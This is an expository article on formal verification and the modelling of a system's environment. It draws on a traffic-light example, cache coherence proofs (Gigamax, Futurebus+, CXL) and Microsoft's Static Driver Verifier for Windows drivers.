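# Formal verification when a system's interface to its environment is undefined

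## What a formal proof covers and what an interface is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers require. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs in software and to analyse embedded controllers. A test tries one case at a time, whereas a proof covers all cases, including those nobody thought to try. But someone has to describe the system and its surroundings in mathematical terms, and the proof applies to the real system only as far as those descriptions are accurate.

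Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argued in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that describing a system's environment would be a central difficulty in verifying AI. Their examples of past success in formal verification were cache coherence protocols, which keep several processors' copies of the same data consistent, and device drivers, the programs through which an operating system runs a disk or a printer. Both, they wrote, have a well-defined interface with their environment. A self-driving car does not, because it may be impossible even to list the features of a busy street that a model would have to include. They restated the claim in 2022, but based it on experience rather than a theorem or a measurement. How much the claim rules out depends on what a proof needs from an interface.

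### System, environment, specification

A verifier, the program that carries out the check, takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of the environment (E) and the property to be proved, or specification (Φ). The question is whether S, running together with E, satisfies Φ, which logicians write as

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

Formal verification checks whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a property Φ, and the answer is yes or no. Some tools back a yes with a proof or certificate. A no usually comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the system violates Φ, which engineers value highly for debugging. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives typical pairings of S and E. If S is the code of a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. If S is a controller, E is a model of whatever closes the loop between its commands and its measurements. In Wing's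 account, the reason for writing E down is to make the assumptions about the environment explicit.

S and E are usually transition systems. A transition system consists of a set of states, some of which are initial, and a relation that lists which states may follow which. An execution is a path through these states. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, draws S and E as boxes in a loop. The system has internal variables x_S and the environment has internal variables x_E. The system receives sensor readings y and sends actuator outputs z, which together form the interface. Changes in x_E, such as a lorry passing, reach the system only through y.

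Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, describe joining the two models as turning open systems into a closed one. S is open on its own because it takes inputs from outside. In the joined model, E generates all of S's inputs and S generates all of E's, so no external inputs remain. Joining the models this way assumes that, in the real world, nothing except E acts on S.

Most of the properties at issue in this field are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. For example, two processes must never write to the same location at once, or a car must never hit anything. The simplest form of a safety property is "p holds in every state of every execution". Liveness properties, by contrast, require that something good eventually happens. There are two main ways to prove a safety property. In theorem proving, a person derives Φ from axioms by rules of inference,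 often with a program's help. In model checking, a program searches the states that the closed system can reach for one that violates Φ. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall that automatic search was attractive because proofs made by hand worked for small programs but became too hard to construct for large ones.

The search may involve too many states to store one by one. A system and environment with 100 true-or-false variables between them can have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states. Model checkers can sometimes avoid this problem by representing sets of states as logical formulas. Emerson and colleagues report checks on systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states.

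### A pedestrian crossing

Lee and Seshia work through an example small enough to follow by hand. S is the controller of a traffic light. It can be red, green, yellow or "pending", meaning someone is waiting to cross but the green phase has not yet run its minimum time. A counter tracks how long each phase has lasted. E is a model of pedestrians with three states: nobody there, somebody waiting, and somebody crossing. A pedestrian may arrive at any tick of the clock, or never. Φ is the property that the light is never green while someone is crossing.

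The search begins with a red light, a pedestrian crossing and the counter at 0. It adds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable from those, and stops when a step adds nothing new. For sixty steps only the counter changes. On the sixty-first the light turns green and the crossing empties. At the end the search has reached these states:

| Light | Pedestrians | Counter | Number of states |
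|---|---|---|---|
| red | crossing | 0 to 60 | 61 |
| green | none | 0 to 60 | 61 |
| pending | waiting | 1 to 60 | 60 |
| yellow | waiting | 0 to 5 | 6 |

That makes 188 states. None of them combines a green light with a crossing pedestrian, so the property holds in every execution of the model.

Lee and Seshia then delete the counter and let the light change, or fail to change, at arbitrary moments. Only four states remain, one for each row of the table. The simplified model can do things the original cannot, such as stay yellow forever, whereas the original must leave yellow within five ticks. But it can also do everything the original can, and green and crossing still never occur together in it, so they never occur together in the original either.

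### Why a loose model is enough for a proof

The same reasoning applies to the environment. Suppose the model over-approximates the real environment, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real one and possibly more. Then every execution of S in the real environment is also an execution of S in the model, so if Φ holds in all the model's executions, it holds in all the real ones. The modeller need not know how the environment works, because the model can permit every behaviour wherever the real behaviour is unknown. Such a model is nondeterministic, which means it may take any allowed step at any time and attaches no probabilities to the steps. The pedestrian who may arrive at any tick is an example.

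For state machines, Emerson and colleagues cite a theorem of Clarke, Grumberg and Long that makes the argument exact. It requires a mapping from the states of the detailed model to those of the loose one that sends the initial state to the initial state, preserves the facts used in Φ, and gives every detailed transition a counterpart in the loose model. Any property about all executions then transfers from the loose model to the detailed one, but a property asserting that some execution exists may not. For example, "the system can always be restarted" might be true of the loose model only because its extra behaviours include a restart that the real machine lacks.

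A property that fails in the simplified model may still hold in the detailed one. For example, the four-state model violates the property "the light is never yellow for more than ten ticks". The verifier would produce an execution in which the light stays yellow, but this counterexample is spurious because the controller with its counter has no such execution. The standard repair is to replay the counterexample on the detailed model and, if it cannot happen there, put back the detail that rules it out and search again. Model checkers for software run this loop automatically. The loop requires a detailed model, which for S is the program or circuit design, since that is already precise. An environment such as a street has no such model, so somebody has to judge whether traffic could do what the counterexample describes.

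The verifier also does not check that the model includes everything the real environment can do. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe one gap that a proof closes and two that it leaves open. If the proof tool is correct, a sound proof establishes that the program meets the stated requirements in every execution the environment model allows. It cannot establish that the requirements express what people wanted, or that the model matches the place where the program will run. In one of their examples, a proof that data survive a crash relies on an assumption about when a storage device writes to disk. The actual device violates that assumption, so data can be lost even though the proof contains no error.

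Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the dependence into a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model; x is the material used at design time, such as training data; w is the real system; e is the conditions it meets; and u is all four together. If the model has the property Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the corresponding property G. The verifier determines whether the model has Ĝ, but evidence for A has to come from elsewhere. Over-approximation makes that evidence easier to obtain, because assuming that the environment does nothing outside a large set is weaker than assuming that it behaves in exactly one way.

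### What "well defined" has to mean

In the second version of their paper, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) called the interface in the success stories well defined and said that a nondeterministic environment model is usually acceptable in those cases. Seshia's 2019 paper uses the more precise term "interface variables" and adds a sentence that reappears in the 2020 version: "The environment can only influence the system through this interface." Together, these statements contain three separate conditions.

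1. Engineers can list every variable through which environment and system affect each other.
2. Environment and system affect each other in no other way.
3. An environment model that leaves those variables free, or constrains them only lightly, still permits a useful proof.

Strictly speaking, only the first two conditions determine whether an interface is well defined. The third concerns how much a proof can achieve across it. The successes needed all three, but a system can meet only some of them.

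The list of variables needs to contain only those that bear on Φ. In the crossing example, the counter accounts for nearly all of the 188 states but has no effect on whether green and crossing coincide. Leaving a variable out is safe only if the model still permits every effect the variable could have on the ones that remain. Lee and Seshia knew what the counter does, so they could free exactly the transitions that depend on it. Nobody can do this for a feature of a street that nobody has thought of. Unknown features may also affect the specification. Seshia notes that "the car keeps its distance from every object" refers to a set of objects that the designer does not fully know, so the property as written cannot be guaranteed at run time.

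The requirement that no other channel exists can fail even when every listed variable is correct. Lee and Seshia describe a short routine for modular exponentiation, an operation in which the exponent is often a secret cryptographic key. The routine's declared interface takes in numbers and returns a number. When they timed it for the sixteen possible values of a four-bit exponent, the running times fell into five clusters, between about 600 and 925 processor cycles, depending on how many of the exponent's bits were 1. Someone who can time the routine can therefore learn something about the key. A proof that the routine returns the right number would still be valid, but it would not rule out this leak, because the model does not include running time as a variable. Undeclared channels can also carry influence into a system, as when attackers inject faults into a device to alter its execution.

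The proof lets the pedestrians in E arrive at any time, but it holds only if they cross as the model assumes. In the model, they start to cross only when the light is red, and the crossing empties at the very tick when the light turns green. Without those constraints, the search would soon find a pedestrian in front of moving traffic. No controller could prevent this, because a light cannot hold anyone back. The counterexample would also be realistic, since people do cross against the light and some walk slowly. The difficulty grows with cars in place of pedestrians, and Seshia and colleagues expect a purely nondeterministic model of traffic to yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They do not say how loose a model can be before this happens, and the limit presumably depends on how many false alarms an engineer is willing to sort through.

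Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. An engineer who cannot list the variables of the street can move the boundary inwards and treat the stream of camera images as the driving software's environment. In the braking example that Seshia and colleagues use, each image has 1000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which allows 256 to the power 1,800,000 different images. The list of variables is still finite and fully known, and it includes everything the camera picks up from the street. But if the images are unconstrained, the possible streams include some in which the pedestrian ahead never appears. No braking system can be safe against those, so a useful proof needs a further assumption linking the images to what is on the road.

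Researchers seldom state such an assumption when they publish a proof. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. They labelled each assumption by subject, and 53.8% of the labels concerned how the system had been modelled. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, although safety was the most common guarantee. Some of the missing assumptions may be built into the abstract models without anyone noticing, a possibility Li and colleagues raise for perception. The proofs would then depend on assumptions that a reader cannot check.

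## Cache coherence protocols, where any sequence of requests is allowed

Each processing unit, or core, in a multicore processor usually keeps copies of recently used data in its own small, fast memory, called a cache. If two cores each hold a copy of a location that contains 0, and one of them writes 1 to its copy, the other will keep reading 0 unless its copy is removed or updated. A cache coherence protocol is the set of rules and messages that the caches use to prevent this. It tracks memory in small blocks called lines and treats each line separately, so an example needs only one line.

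### A protocol with three states

In a basic protocol, each cache is in one of three states with respect to the line. Modified (M) means that this cache has the only valid copy and its core may read and write it. Shared (S) means that the core may read the copy but not write to it, and other caches may have copies too. Invalid (I) means that the cache has no usable copy. Three kinds of event can change these states:

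- **Load.** If the cache is in M or S, the core reads its copy and nothing changes. If it is in I, any cache in M first writes its data back to memory and drops to S. The loading cache then fetches the line and enters S.
- **Store.** If the cache is in M, the core writes at once. Otherwise every other cache drops to I, writing its data back first if it was in M, and the storing cache enters M.
- **Evict.** The cache discards the line to make room for another, after writing back any modified data, and enters I.

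The environment consists of the cores, any of which may load, store or evict at any time, in any order, or never. The proof must show that a cache line has either one writer or any number of readers, so if one cache is in M (Modified), all the others are in I (Invalid). For now, each event happens in a single uninterruptible step.

With two caches, a search that starts with both in I reaches six combinations of states. The table lists what happens in each when core 1 acts. Core 2's moves are symmetric.

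| Caches 1 and 2 | Core 1 loads | Core 1 stores | Core 1 evicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, I | S, I | M, I | I, I |
| S, I | S, I | M, I | I, I |
| M, I | M, I | M, I | I, I |
| I, S | S, S | M, I | I, S |
| S, S | S, S | M, I | I, S |
| I, M | S, S | M, I | I, M |

Every entry is one of the six combinations in the left-hand column, so no sequence of requests can produce any other combination. Only the other three combinations (M with M, M with S, and S with M) violate the property.

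n caches have 3ⁿ combinations of states. The property allows 2ⁿ + n of them: the 2ⁿ in which every cache is in S or I, and the n in which one cache is in M and the rest are in I. That is 6 of 9 combinations for two caches, 11 of 27 for three, and 1,034 of 59,049 for ten. The proof does not depend on n. A load leaves no cache in M unless the loading cache was already in M, a store leaves every other cache in I, and an eviction only removes a copy.

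Suppose a designer forgets one invalidation, so that a store to a line in S leaves the other shared copies valid. Core 1 loads, giving S, I. Core 2 loads, giving S, S. Core 1 stores, giving M, S, and core 2 can now read the old value. This three-step execution is the shortest counterexample. If core 2 then stores, both caches are in M, so the faulty protocol can reach all nine combinations. The bug can appear only when two cores hold the line at once.

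### Why the proof can leave the cores unconstrained

The proof assumed nothing about the programs on the cores. A loose environment model often produces spurious counterexamples, but this one does not, because every sequence of loads and stores it allows could come from some program, and a processor has to work with any program.

The protocol also controls when a request takes effect. Unlike a traffic light, which cannot hold a pedestrian back, a cache can make its core wait until the other copies are gone. In the Gigamax, for example, a multiprocessor built by Encore Computer Corporation, a cache that was already waiting for a block of memory would cancel any other processor's read request for that block, and the other processor had to try again later (McMillan, *Symbolic Model Checking*, 1992).

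This control makes safety easy to achieve, perhaps too easy, since a protocol that never granted any request would satisfy the one-writer property. Verifiers therefore also need to check that requests can be granted.

In a real machine, a store takes many steps. The request, invalidations and replies travel as separate messages, and other cores can start their own requests in the meantime, so the network is also part of the environment. McMillan let messages in the Gigamax model wait for an arbitrary time, which covered both slow links and any number of messages about other blocks in the same queue. The model contained only one block, so it could not represent a cache running out of room. McMillan instead let shared copies disappear at any moment, which covered every policy a cache might use to choose what to evict. The interface is complete for coherence, but the model omits how long a load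 takes, and a program may still learn something from that.

### Errors in the Gigamax and in two IEEE standards

The Gigamax grouped its processors into clusters, each with its own bus, and linked the clusters through a global bus. McMillan checked whether every processor could, from any reachable state, still obtain permission to read the block and permission to write it. The property failed, and the model checker SMV took under ten minutes on a Sun workstation to produce an execution that ended in deadlock.

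The deadlock arises when messages cross. A processor in the cluster where the block's main memory is located sends a read request while a processor in another cluster owns the block. Before the request arrives, a third cluster requests the block, and the owner writes it back to main memory. The third cluster then requests it again. Two requests are now under way, each stuck behind a bus that the other has blocked.

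Encore's engineers had not anticipated this deadlock, and their simulations had not shown it. It lies thirteen transitions deep, and each state on the path has between 6 and 12 possible successors. McMillan estimated that a random simulation run would follow that path with a probability between about 8 in 100 billion and 9 in a thousand trillion. The engineers changed the protocol, and the corrected version passed with up to 12 caches.

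Coherence needed a weaker definition than in the three-state example. For speed, the Gigamax let a processor write before its invalidation had reached every remote cache, so a shared copy could briefly be out of date. McMillan instead proved that all processors see the writes to a block in the same order. He assumed that processors write only increasing values and chose an arbitrary threshold. Although data values are unlimited, he then needed only one bit per copy, to record whether its value was below the threshold. If no processor can read a value below the threshold after reading one at or above it, then, since the threshold was arbitrary, no processor sees the writes out of order.

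Soon afterwards Edmund Clarke and his students at Carnegie Mellon used SMV on the coherence protocol of Futurebus+, a bus standard of the engineering association IEEE. Work on the protocol had begun in 1988, but all earlier attempts to validate it had been informal. Clarke and Wing (1996), in *Formal Methods*, report that the team found several previously undetected errors, apparently the first found in an IEEE standard with an automatic verification tool. The study covered configurations of up to eight processors and three buses, according to Poturalski's (2005) lecture slides, *Weryfikacja Futurebus+*.

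One of the errors can occur on a single bus. Futurebus+ has a fourth state, exclusive-unmodified, for a cache that has the only copy of a line and has not changed it. That cache's processor may write to the line without notifying the other caches. Suppose processor 1 is in this state when processor 2 asks to read the line. The memory postpones its response, which the standard allows, and processor 1 stays in its exclusive state. Processor 1 then writes to the line. When the memory responds, processor 2 receives the old value and enters the shared state. Clarke's team proposed that a processor should switch to the shared state as soon as it detects that the memory has postponed a response.

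The standard also did not specify how the bridges between buses should behave. The team modelled them as largely nondeterministic, so it could start the search without settling the missing details. Clarke (1994), in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, considered the resulting unambiguous model a useful product in itself, both for the committee and for board designers.

David Dill's group at Stanford took a different approach with Murphi, a verifier that enumerates the reachable states one by one. They applied it to another IEEE standard, the Scalable Coherent Interface, and built their model directly from the C code that defines the standard to avoid translation errors. Clarke and Wing note that the group could check only small instances but still found several errors, from uninitialised variables to subtle mistakes in logic. Engineers had by then discussed, simulated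 and even implemented the protocol. Stern and Dill reported errors in *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol* while the verification was still under way.

### State explosion and any number of caches

A free environment causes few false alarms here, but it increases computing time because the search has to cover every order in which requests and messages can occur. Clarke, Grumberg and Long recall in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that the first model checkers could handle only a few thousand states. SMV could handle many more by storing sets of states as formulas.

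The three-state protocol shows why this works for caches. The number of legal combinations roughly doubles with each cache added. But one can check whether a combination is legal by going through the caches in order and remembering only whether all of them so far are in state I, some are in S, or one is in M. The formula therefore grows in proportion to the number of caches. McMillan gives the same explanation for the Gigamax, where the number of states grew exponentially with the number of caches but the running time grew only polynomially.

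The trick has limits. When McMillan kept the number of caches fixed and modeled two memory blocks, some runs took up to a week and others never finished. Enumeration can take too long even with one block. *The Open-Source BlackParrot-BedRock Cache Coherence System* (2025) reports an estimate of 175 days to check a traditional four-state protocol with eight caches, using a descendant of Murphi. The team's own protocol has far fewer reachable states, and checking it was up to 66 times faster with six caches.

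Checking a protocol with eight caches also doesn't prove it correct with nine, because an error might need more caches than the model has. McMillan considered a direct check of 100 Gigamax processors infeasible, so he used induction. He looked for a loosely specified processor that could reproduce every behaviour of itself with a real processor attached. Such a processor can then reproduce its behaviour with any number of real processors attached. McMillan began with the ordinary processor model, and the model checker twice found a behaviour that was possible with two processors but not with one. After he added both behaviours to the model, the check succeeded, and the loose processor could stand in for any number of processors on a cluster bus. His later paper *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking* covers the protocol of Stanford's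 FLASH multiprocessor for any number of processors.

Chou, Mannava and Park described another method in *A simple method for parameterized verification of cache coherence protocols*. It keeps two caches in full detail and replaces all the others with one abstract cache that may at first do anything. The rest of the machine becomes part of the two detailed caches' environment, and this time a free environment does produce spurious counterexamples. For instance, the abstract cache might act as the line's owner and supply it to cache 2 while cache 1 is in M.

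An engineer writes down a rule that excludes such a counterexample, here that a cache supplies data as owner only when no other cache is in M. The engineer then restricts the abstract cache to obey this rule, and the model checker verifies that the detailed caches obey it too. The argument avoids circularity by induction over time. If every cache has obeyed the rule so far, the restricted model covers everything that can happen in the next step, and the check shows that the detailed caches obey the rule in that step as well. All caches follow the same protocol, so the result also holds for the ones that the abstract cache replaced. The engineer can prove this assumption about the environment only because the environment consists of more copies of the system.

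### The CXL standard

Compute Express Link (CXL) is an industry standard that lets accelerators and other devices keep coherent copies of a host processor's memory. In *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence*, Tan, Donaldson and Wickerson (2024) translated the coherence part of the standard from English prose into a formal model with 68 transition rules, in which each device's program is a list of loads, stores and evictions. They then proved the one-writer property in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks each step of a proof by machine.

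They also tested whether the standard's restrictions are necessary. One test shows how much freedom the network can have. In this test, two devices start in state I, device 1 asks to write, and device 2 asks to read.

1. The host handles the read first and sends device 2 its permission and the data.
2. Before these arrive, the host handles the write and sends device 2 an order to invalidate its copy.
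3. The order overtakes the permission. Device 2 has no copy yet, so it confirms at once that it is invalid.
4. The permission and the data arrive, and device 2 enters S. The host has its confirmation and lets device 1 enter M.

The result is one device in M while another is in S, the same illegal combination that the missing invalidation produced earlier. CXL prevents this by forbidding an invalidation order from overtaking a permission on its way to the same device. The network may therefore delay messages indefinitely, but it may not reorder these two. This is a safe assumption about the environment because the companies that implement CXL also build the channels and must follow the standard.

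A proof by induction has to show that no rule can lead from a good state to a bad one, and the one-writer property alone is too weak for this. For example, it holds in a state where device 2 is in M and device 1 is about to receive permission to enter M. No execution reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out. Tan and colleagues kept adding conditions until they had 796, then had to show that each of the 68 rules preserves every condition, which required over 53,000 lemmas. The work took about 12 person-months and produced some 211,000 lines, fewer than 10,000 of them written by hand. Automated provers handled more than 99% of the proof goals.

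They found all five of the problems they reported in the standard while writing the model. The problems were an inconsistency, a redundancy, an inefficiency and two unclear passages. One rule limited how many invalidation orders and similar requests the host could have outstanding "per cacheline address per device", which readers could interpret in two ways, neither quite right. The consortium tentatively accepted four of the proposed changes and was still discussing the fifth.

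The theorem covers two devices and one memory location. In 14 of the rules, it assumes that the host knows the exact state of every device's cache, which would be too slow in real hardware. It does not show that a read always returns the latest value or that the protocol cannot deadlock.

### From the protocol to the circuit

These proofs concern protocols, but a chip contains a circuit that is supposed to implement one, so McMillan called a proof of the protocol only half the story. Some properties, including absence of deadlock, may hold in a loose model but not in a detailed one. Encore's engineers knew of an example in the Gigamax. When its memory was busy, it rejected new requests, but each rejected request stayed in the memory's pipeline for four clock cycles. A processor that tried again exactly four cycles later met its own old request, and this could repeat forever. The protocol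 model did not include the pipeline, so checking that model could not have revealed the problem.

A mistake can also enter during translation into hardware, as with the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996, *Computer-aided verification*). According to Intel, the designers used a faulty script to put a table of values onto the chip. The table was probably correct, but the script left out a few entries.

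Large industrial protocols may be too complex to verify completely, even without modeling the circuit. *TLA Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols* reports that researchers at Compaq found this to be true of the protocol for a computer based on the Alpha EV6 processor. Their partial results were encouraging enough for the company to start a second project, on the EV7, in which engineers took part.

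One way to narrow the gap is to use the protocol model to generate tests for the circuit. Kriouile (2015), in *Formal Methods for Functional Verification of Cache-Coherent Systems-on-Chip*, did this with STMicroelectronics for chips that follow ACE, a coherence specification from Arm. Kriouile removed some of the specification's requirements from the model and used the resulting counterexamples to identify situations in which coherence was most at risk. Software turned these into tests that engineers could run on the detailed circuit description. The work exposed bugs in the chip design and in the commercial test bench used to check it. These tests cover only some of the circuit's behaviour, so the guarantee for all executions applies only to the protocol.

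## Device drivers and the model of the operating system around them

A device driver interacts with the device it runs and with the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Most drivers run inside the kernel with full access to its memory, so one faulty driver can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. It attributes part of the problem to the kernel's programming interface (API), a large set of functions with complicated rules about when a driver may call them. A driver that breaks a rule usually leaves the system in an inconsistent state that leads to a crash later, which makes the cause hard to find by testing.

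A cache coherence protocol has to cope with any sequence of requests, but a driver may rely on the kernel to behave in certain ways, such as initialising the driver before sending it any work. A kernel model without this restriction would produce false alarms, so somebody has to find out how the kernel behaves and write it down. Microsoft did this for Windows in Static Driver Verifier (SDV), which applies the SLAM verification engine to a driver's source code.

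### Closing an open program

A driver has no main procedure, only routines that the kernel calls when, for instance, an application closes a file or a device raises an interrupt. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, explain how SDV makes a driver into a complete program by adding code above and below it. The code above is a harness, a main procedure that calls the driver's routines as the kernel would. The code below consists of stubs, simplified versions of the kernel functions that the driver calls.

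Many stubs are only a few lines long. The real IoAllocateAdapterChannel function allocates a hardware resource for the driver, while its stub just arbitrarily returns either a success code or the code for insufficient resources. SLAM analyzes both outcomes at every call, so SDV examines the driver's error-handling code as thoroughly as the rest. Ordinary testing seldom runs that code because such calls nearly always succeed.

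The harness comes in two versions. The simple one calls any one driver routine, with arbitrary inputs and from an arbitrary initial state, so a rule that passes holds regardless of what happened before the call. But some routines are correct only because an earlier routine prepared their data. For rules where this matters, SDV uses a longer harness that initialises the driver, adds and starts the device, calls any one routine, removes the device and unloads the driver. This produces fewer false alarms but takes more time. The longer harness doesn't try every order in which the kernel might call the routines, because that would take too much computation, so it could miss an error that needs two particular requests in a row.

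### Checking the spin-lock rule

SDV represents each API rule as a state machine that changes state when the driver calls certain functions. One rule requires a driver to alternate between acquiring and releasing a spin lock, which stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. The state machine for this rule has two states, unlocked and locked, and it calls an error routine if the driver acquires a locked lock or releases an unlocked one. SDV inserts this state machine into the driver's code, so the driver can break the rule only if the combined program can reach the error routine.

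Ball and colleagues illustrate the check with a routine that processes waiting requests. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
repeat
    acquire the lock
    old = packets
    if a request is waiting
        take it off the list
        release the lock
        process it
        packets = packets + 1
until packets = old
release the lock
```

The routine is correct because the lock and the packet counter change together. If a request was waiting, the routine has released the lock and incremented the counter, so it repeats the loop and acquires the lock again. If no request was waiting, the routine still holds the lock and the counter is unchanged, so it leaves the loop and releases the lock.

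SLAM has to discover this connection. It begins with an abstraction that over-approximates the driver, using a single true-or-false variable for whether the lock is held and an arbitrary choice in place of every condition in the code. The model checker soon finds an execution in which the driver acquires the lock, finds no request, repeats the loop anyway and acquires the lock again.

SLAM then replays this path on the original code. The routine has just set `old` equal to `packets`, and nothing on the path changes either of them, so the real loop would have ended and the counterexample is spurious. To exclude it, SLAM adds a second variable that is true when `packets` and `old` differ. Copying `packets` to `old` makes this variable false, increasing `packets` makes it true, and the loop now repeats only when it is true. No execution of the refined abstraction reaches the error routine, so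 no execution of the driver does either.

This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It relies on the rule concerning only a small part of the driver's behavior. A driver with 100,000 lines and one true-or-false variable has about 200,000 states, few enough to search easily. Each added variable can double that number, but on 26 sample drivers SLAM needed only about eight variables at each point in the program. The loop may keep adding variables forever, so SDV stops it after a time limit.

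The replay cannot correct the stubs, because SLAM has the driver's source code but not the kernel's. If a stub returns a value that the real kernel function would never return, the replay includes the same stub and accepts the path.

### A bug in the parallel port driver

The parallel port driver in Windows XP had 24,536 lines of code, and Microsoft distributed the source as an example for other programmers. The driver contained an error that code reviews and extensive testing had missed before SDV found it.

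Windows passes work to drivers in request packets. When a driver has finished with a packet, it calls the kernel function IoCompleteRequest, after which the kernel may reuse the packet's memory. A second call for the same packet can therefore corrupt memory that another part of the system is using. SDV has a rule against this, and it found the following path:

1. The kernel calls the driver's routine for closing the port.
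2. The routine checks a flag and finds that the port is no longer attached to the computer. It completes the request and jumps to its exit code.
3. The exit code, which also serves the normal case, completes the request again.

To trigger the error, a user would have to pull a laptop out of its docking station while the operating system was closing the port, which a tester would be unlikely to try. A harness that starts each routine in an arbitrary state covers this case without modeling docking stations, because one of those states has the flag set.

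A comment in the same routine shows how Windows programmers sometimes learned the rules. The programmer explains that the kernel may send a driver more requests to close the port than to open it, and had learned this "directly from Mr. PnP himself", presumably a colleague responsible for plug-and-play, the part of Windows that handles devices as users attach and remove them. Microsoft could always find out what its kernel did, but its engineers had not written some of it down.

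### False alarms in the first large trial

By 2006 SDV had more than 60 rules. Ball and colleagues ran it on 126 drivers that had been in use for years and that kernel experts had reviewed. It reported 206 defects. The team investigated 65 of them, less than a third, and checked its conclusions with the drivers' developers. Fifty-three (82%) were real errors and 12 were false alarms.

In 93% of 1,664 checks on the 26 sample drivers, SDV proved that the driver obeyed the rule. More than half of those proofs were trivial, because no chain of calls in the driver led to the error routine.

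The team traced nearly all false alarms to the kernel model or the rules. Some stubs were too simple and ignored connections between one kernel call and the next. Sometimes the harness called routines in an order that the kernel never uses. The rules for plug-and-play and power management were especially hard to get right, and kernel experts often disagreed with one another about the details. The team would write a rule, run it, show the resulting errors to the experts and revise the rule if the errors were false, which took "a tremendous amount of time and energy".

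### Did a cleaner interface help?

The drivers in that trial used the Windows Driver Model (WDM), a low-level interface that leaves much of plug-and-play and power management to each driver. Microsoft was then developing a replacement, the Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF), which handles most of this work itself. The verification team wrote rules for KMDF while its designers were still working on it. According to Ball, Levin and Rajamani, if a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface to make verification easier.

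*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) reports far fewer false alarms for drivers that use the KMDF interface than for those that use WDM. With a new version of the engine, false alarms fell from 25.7% to under 4% for WDM drivers and were under 0.05% for KMDF drivers. The WDM results come from 69 drivers and up to 83 rules, and the KMDF results from 51 other drivers and up to 102 rules.

These percentages add together two different things. One is the share of checks that ended without a useful result, usually because SLAM ran out of time or memory. The other is the share of reported defects that were false. The separate figures are more informative:

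| Version of SDV and engine | WDM: no result | WDM: false reports | KMDF: no result | KMDF: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDV 1.6, old engine | 6% | 31 of 157 (19.7%) | 1% | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| SDV 2.0, old engine | 2.1% | 51 of 564 (9.0%) | 0.04% | 0 of 271 |
| SDV 2.0, new engine | 3.3% | 2 of 512 (0.4%) | 0.04% | 0 of 271 |

In SDV 1.6, KMDF's cleaner interface gave it no advantage over WDM in false reports, and its 26% on the combined measure was about the same as WDM's score. The 2006 trial had also shown no advantage, as developers confirmed only 12 of 18 reports on KMDF sample drivers, a lower share than for WDM. KMDF's false reports disappeared in SDV 2.0, even with the old engine. The team attributes this mainly to better rules and a better environment model. The cleaner interface probably made an accurate model easier to write, but SDV still needed one.

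The KMDF drivers were also much smaller than the WDM drivers, which makes the interface's contribution hard to isolate. They were smaller partly because KMDF handles tasks that WDM drivers handle themselves. The code for those tasks is now part of the environment, so a proof about the driver no longer covers it. Some of the difficulty has therefore moved into the framework, though this may be an improvement, since Microsoft can check one framework more carefully than thousands of drivers.

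For WDM drivers, the engine mattered more than the 2006 results suggested. With the same rules and environment model, the new engine cut false reports from 51 to 2. However, it proved that the driver obeyed the rule in only 5 of these cases. It ran out of time or memory in 36 and gave up in 11. Results from the new engine also showed that the old engine had sometimes excluded possible executions and so passed drivers without a valid proof. This probably explains most of the 64 checks that the old engine passed but the new one could not finish.

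The test suites also included drivers in which engineers had planted defects, and each planted defect that SDV found lowered the proportion of false reports. Ball, Levin and Rajamani give less favourable figures for SDV 2.0, with 10% of reported defects false for WDM drivers and 2% for drivers using the newer framework.

Even so, SDV was useful in practice. During the development of Windows 7, it ran after all the other checking tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed all the bugs in its own drivers. Writing rules also became easier. A senior manager had remarked that it took a Ph.D., but software engineers and interns without a background in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0.

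### What a passed check leaves out

SDV checks that a driver uses the kernel's interface correctly, but not that the driver does its job, such as printing a page. Ball and colleagues also list several limits on the guarantee for the rules that SDV does cover. SDV assumes that the driver never writes through an invalid pointer. Such a write could change any variable, including those that the proof relies on. SDV analyses one thread at a time, whereas Windows may run several at once. It treats numbers as unlimited in size, so it can miss overflow errors. Because it works on source code, it cannot find mistakes that the compiler introduces. It also cannot show that a driver will eventually finish a request.

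The rules and the kernel model need upkeep as well. Microsoft has since stopped supporting SDV and left it out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2. In its *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, Microsoft recommends CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns using database-style queries. Microsoft says CodeQL is a better use of its resources and works on more kinds of driver projects, but CodeQL cannot read SDV's rules directly. Some driver developers replied that they would hardly miss SDV, because it had become hard to run and found less than it used to.

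### Linux, where the interface keeps changing

Microsoft controls the Windows kernel and keeps its driver interface stable, so one set of rules and stubs can serve several versions. Linux has no stable interface between the kernel and its drivers. More than 1,000 developers contribute to each version, and they may change an internal function together with every driver that uses it. They do not write specifications for verifiers, so the Linux Driver Verification project at the Institute for System Programming in Moscow has had to work these out itself.

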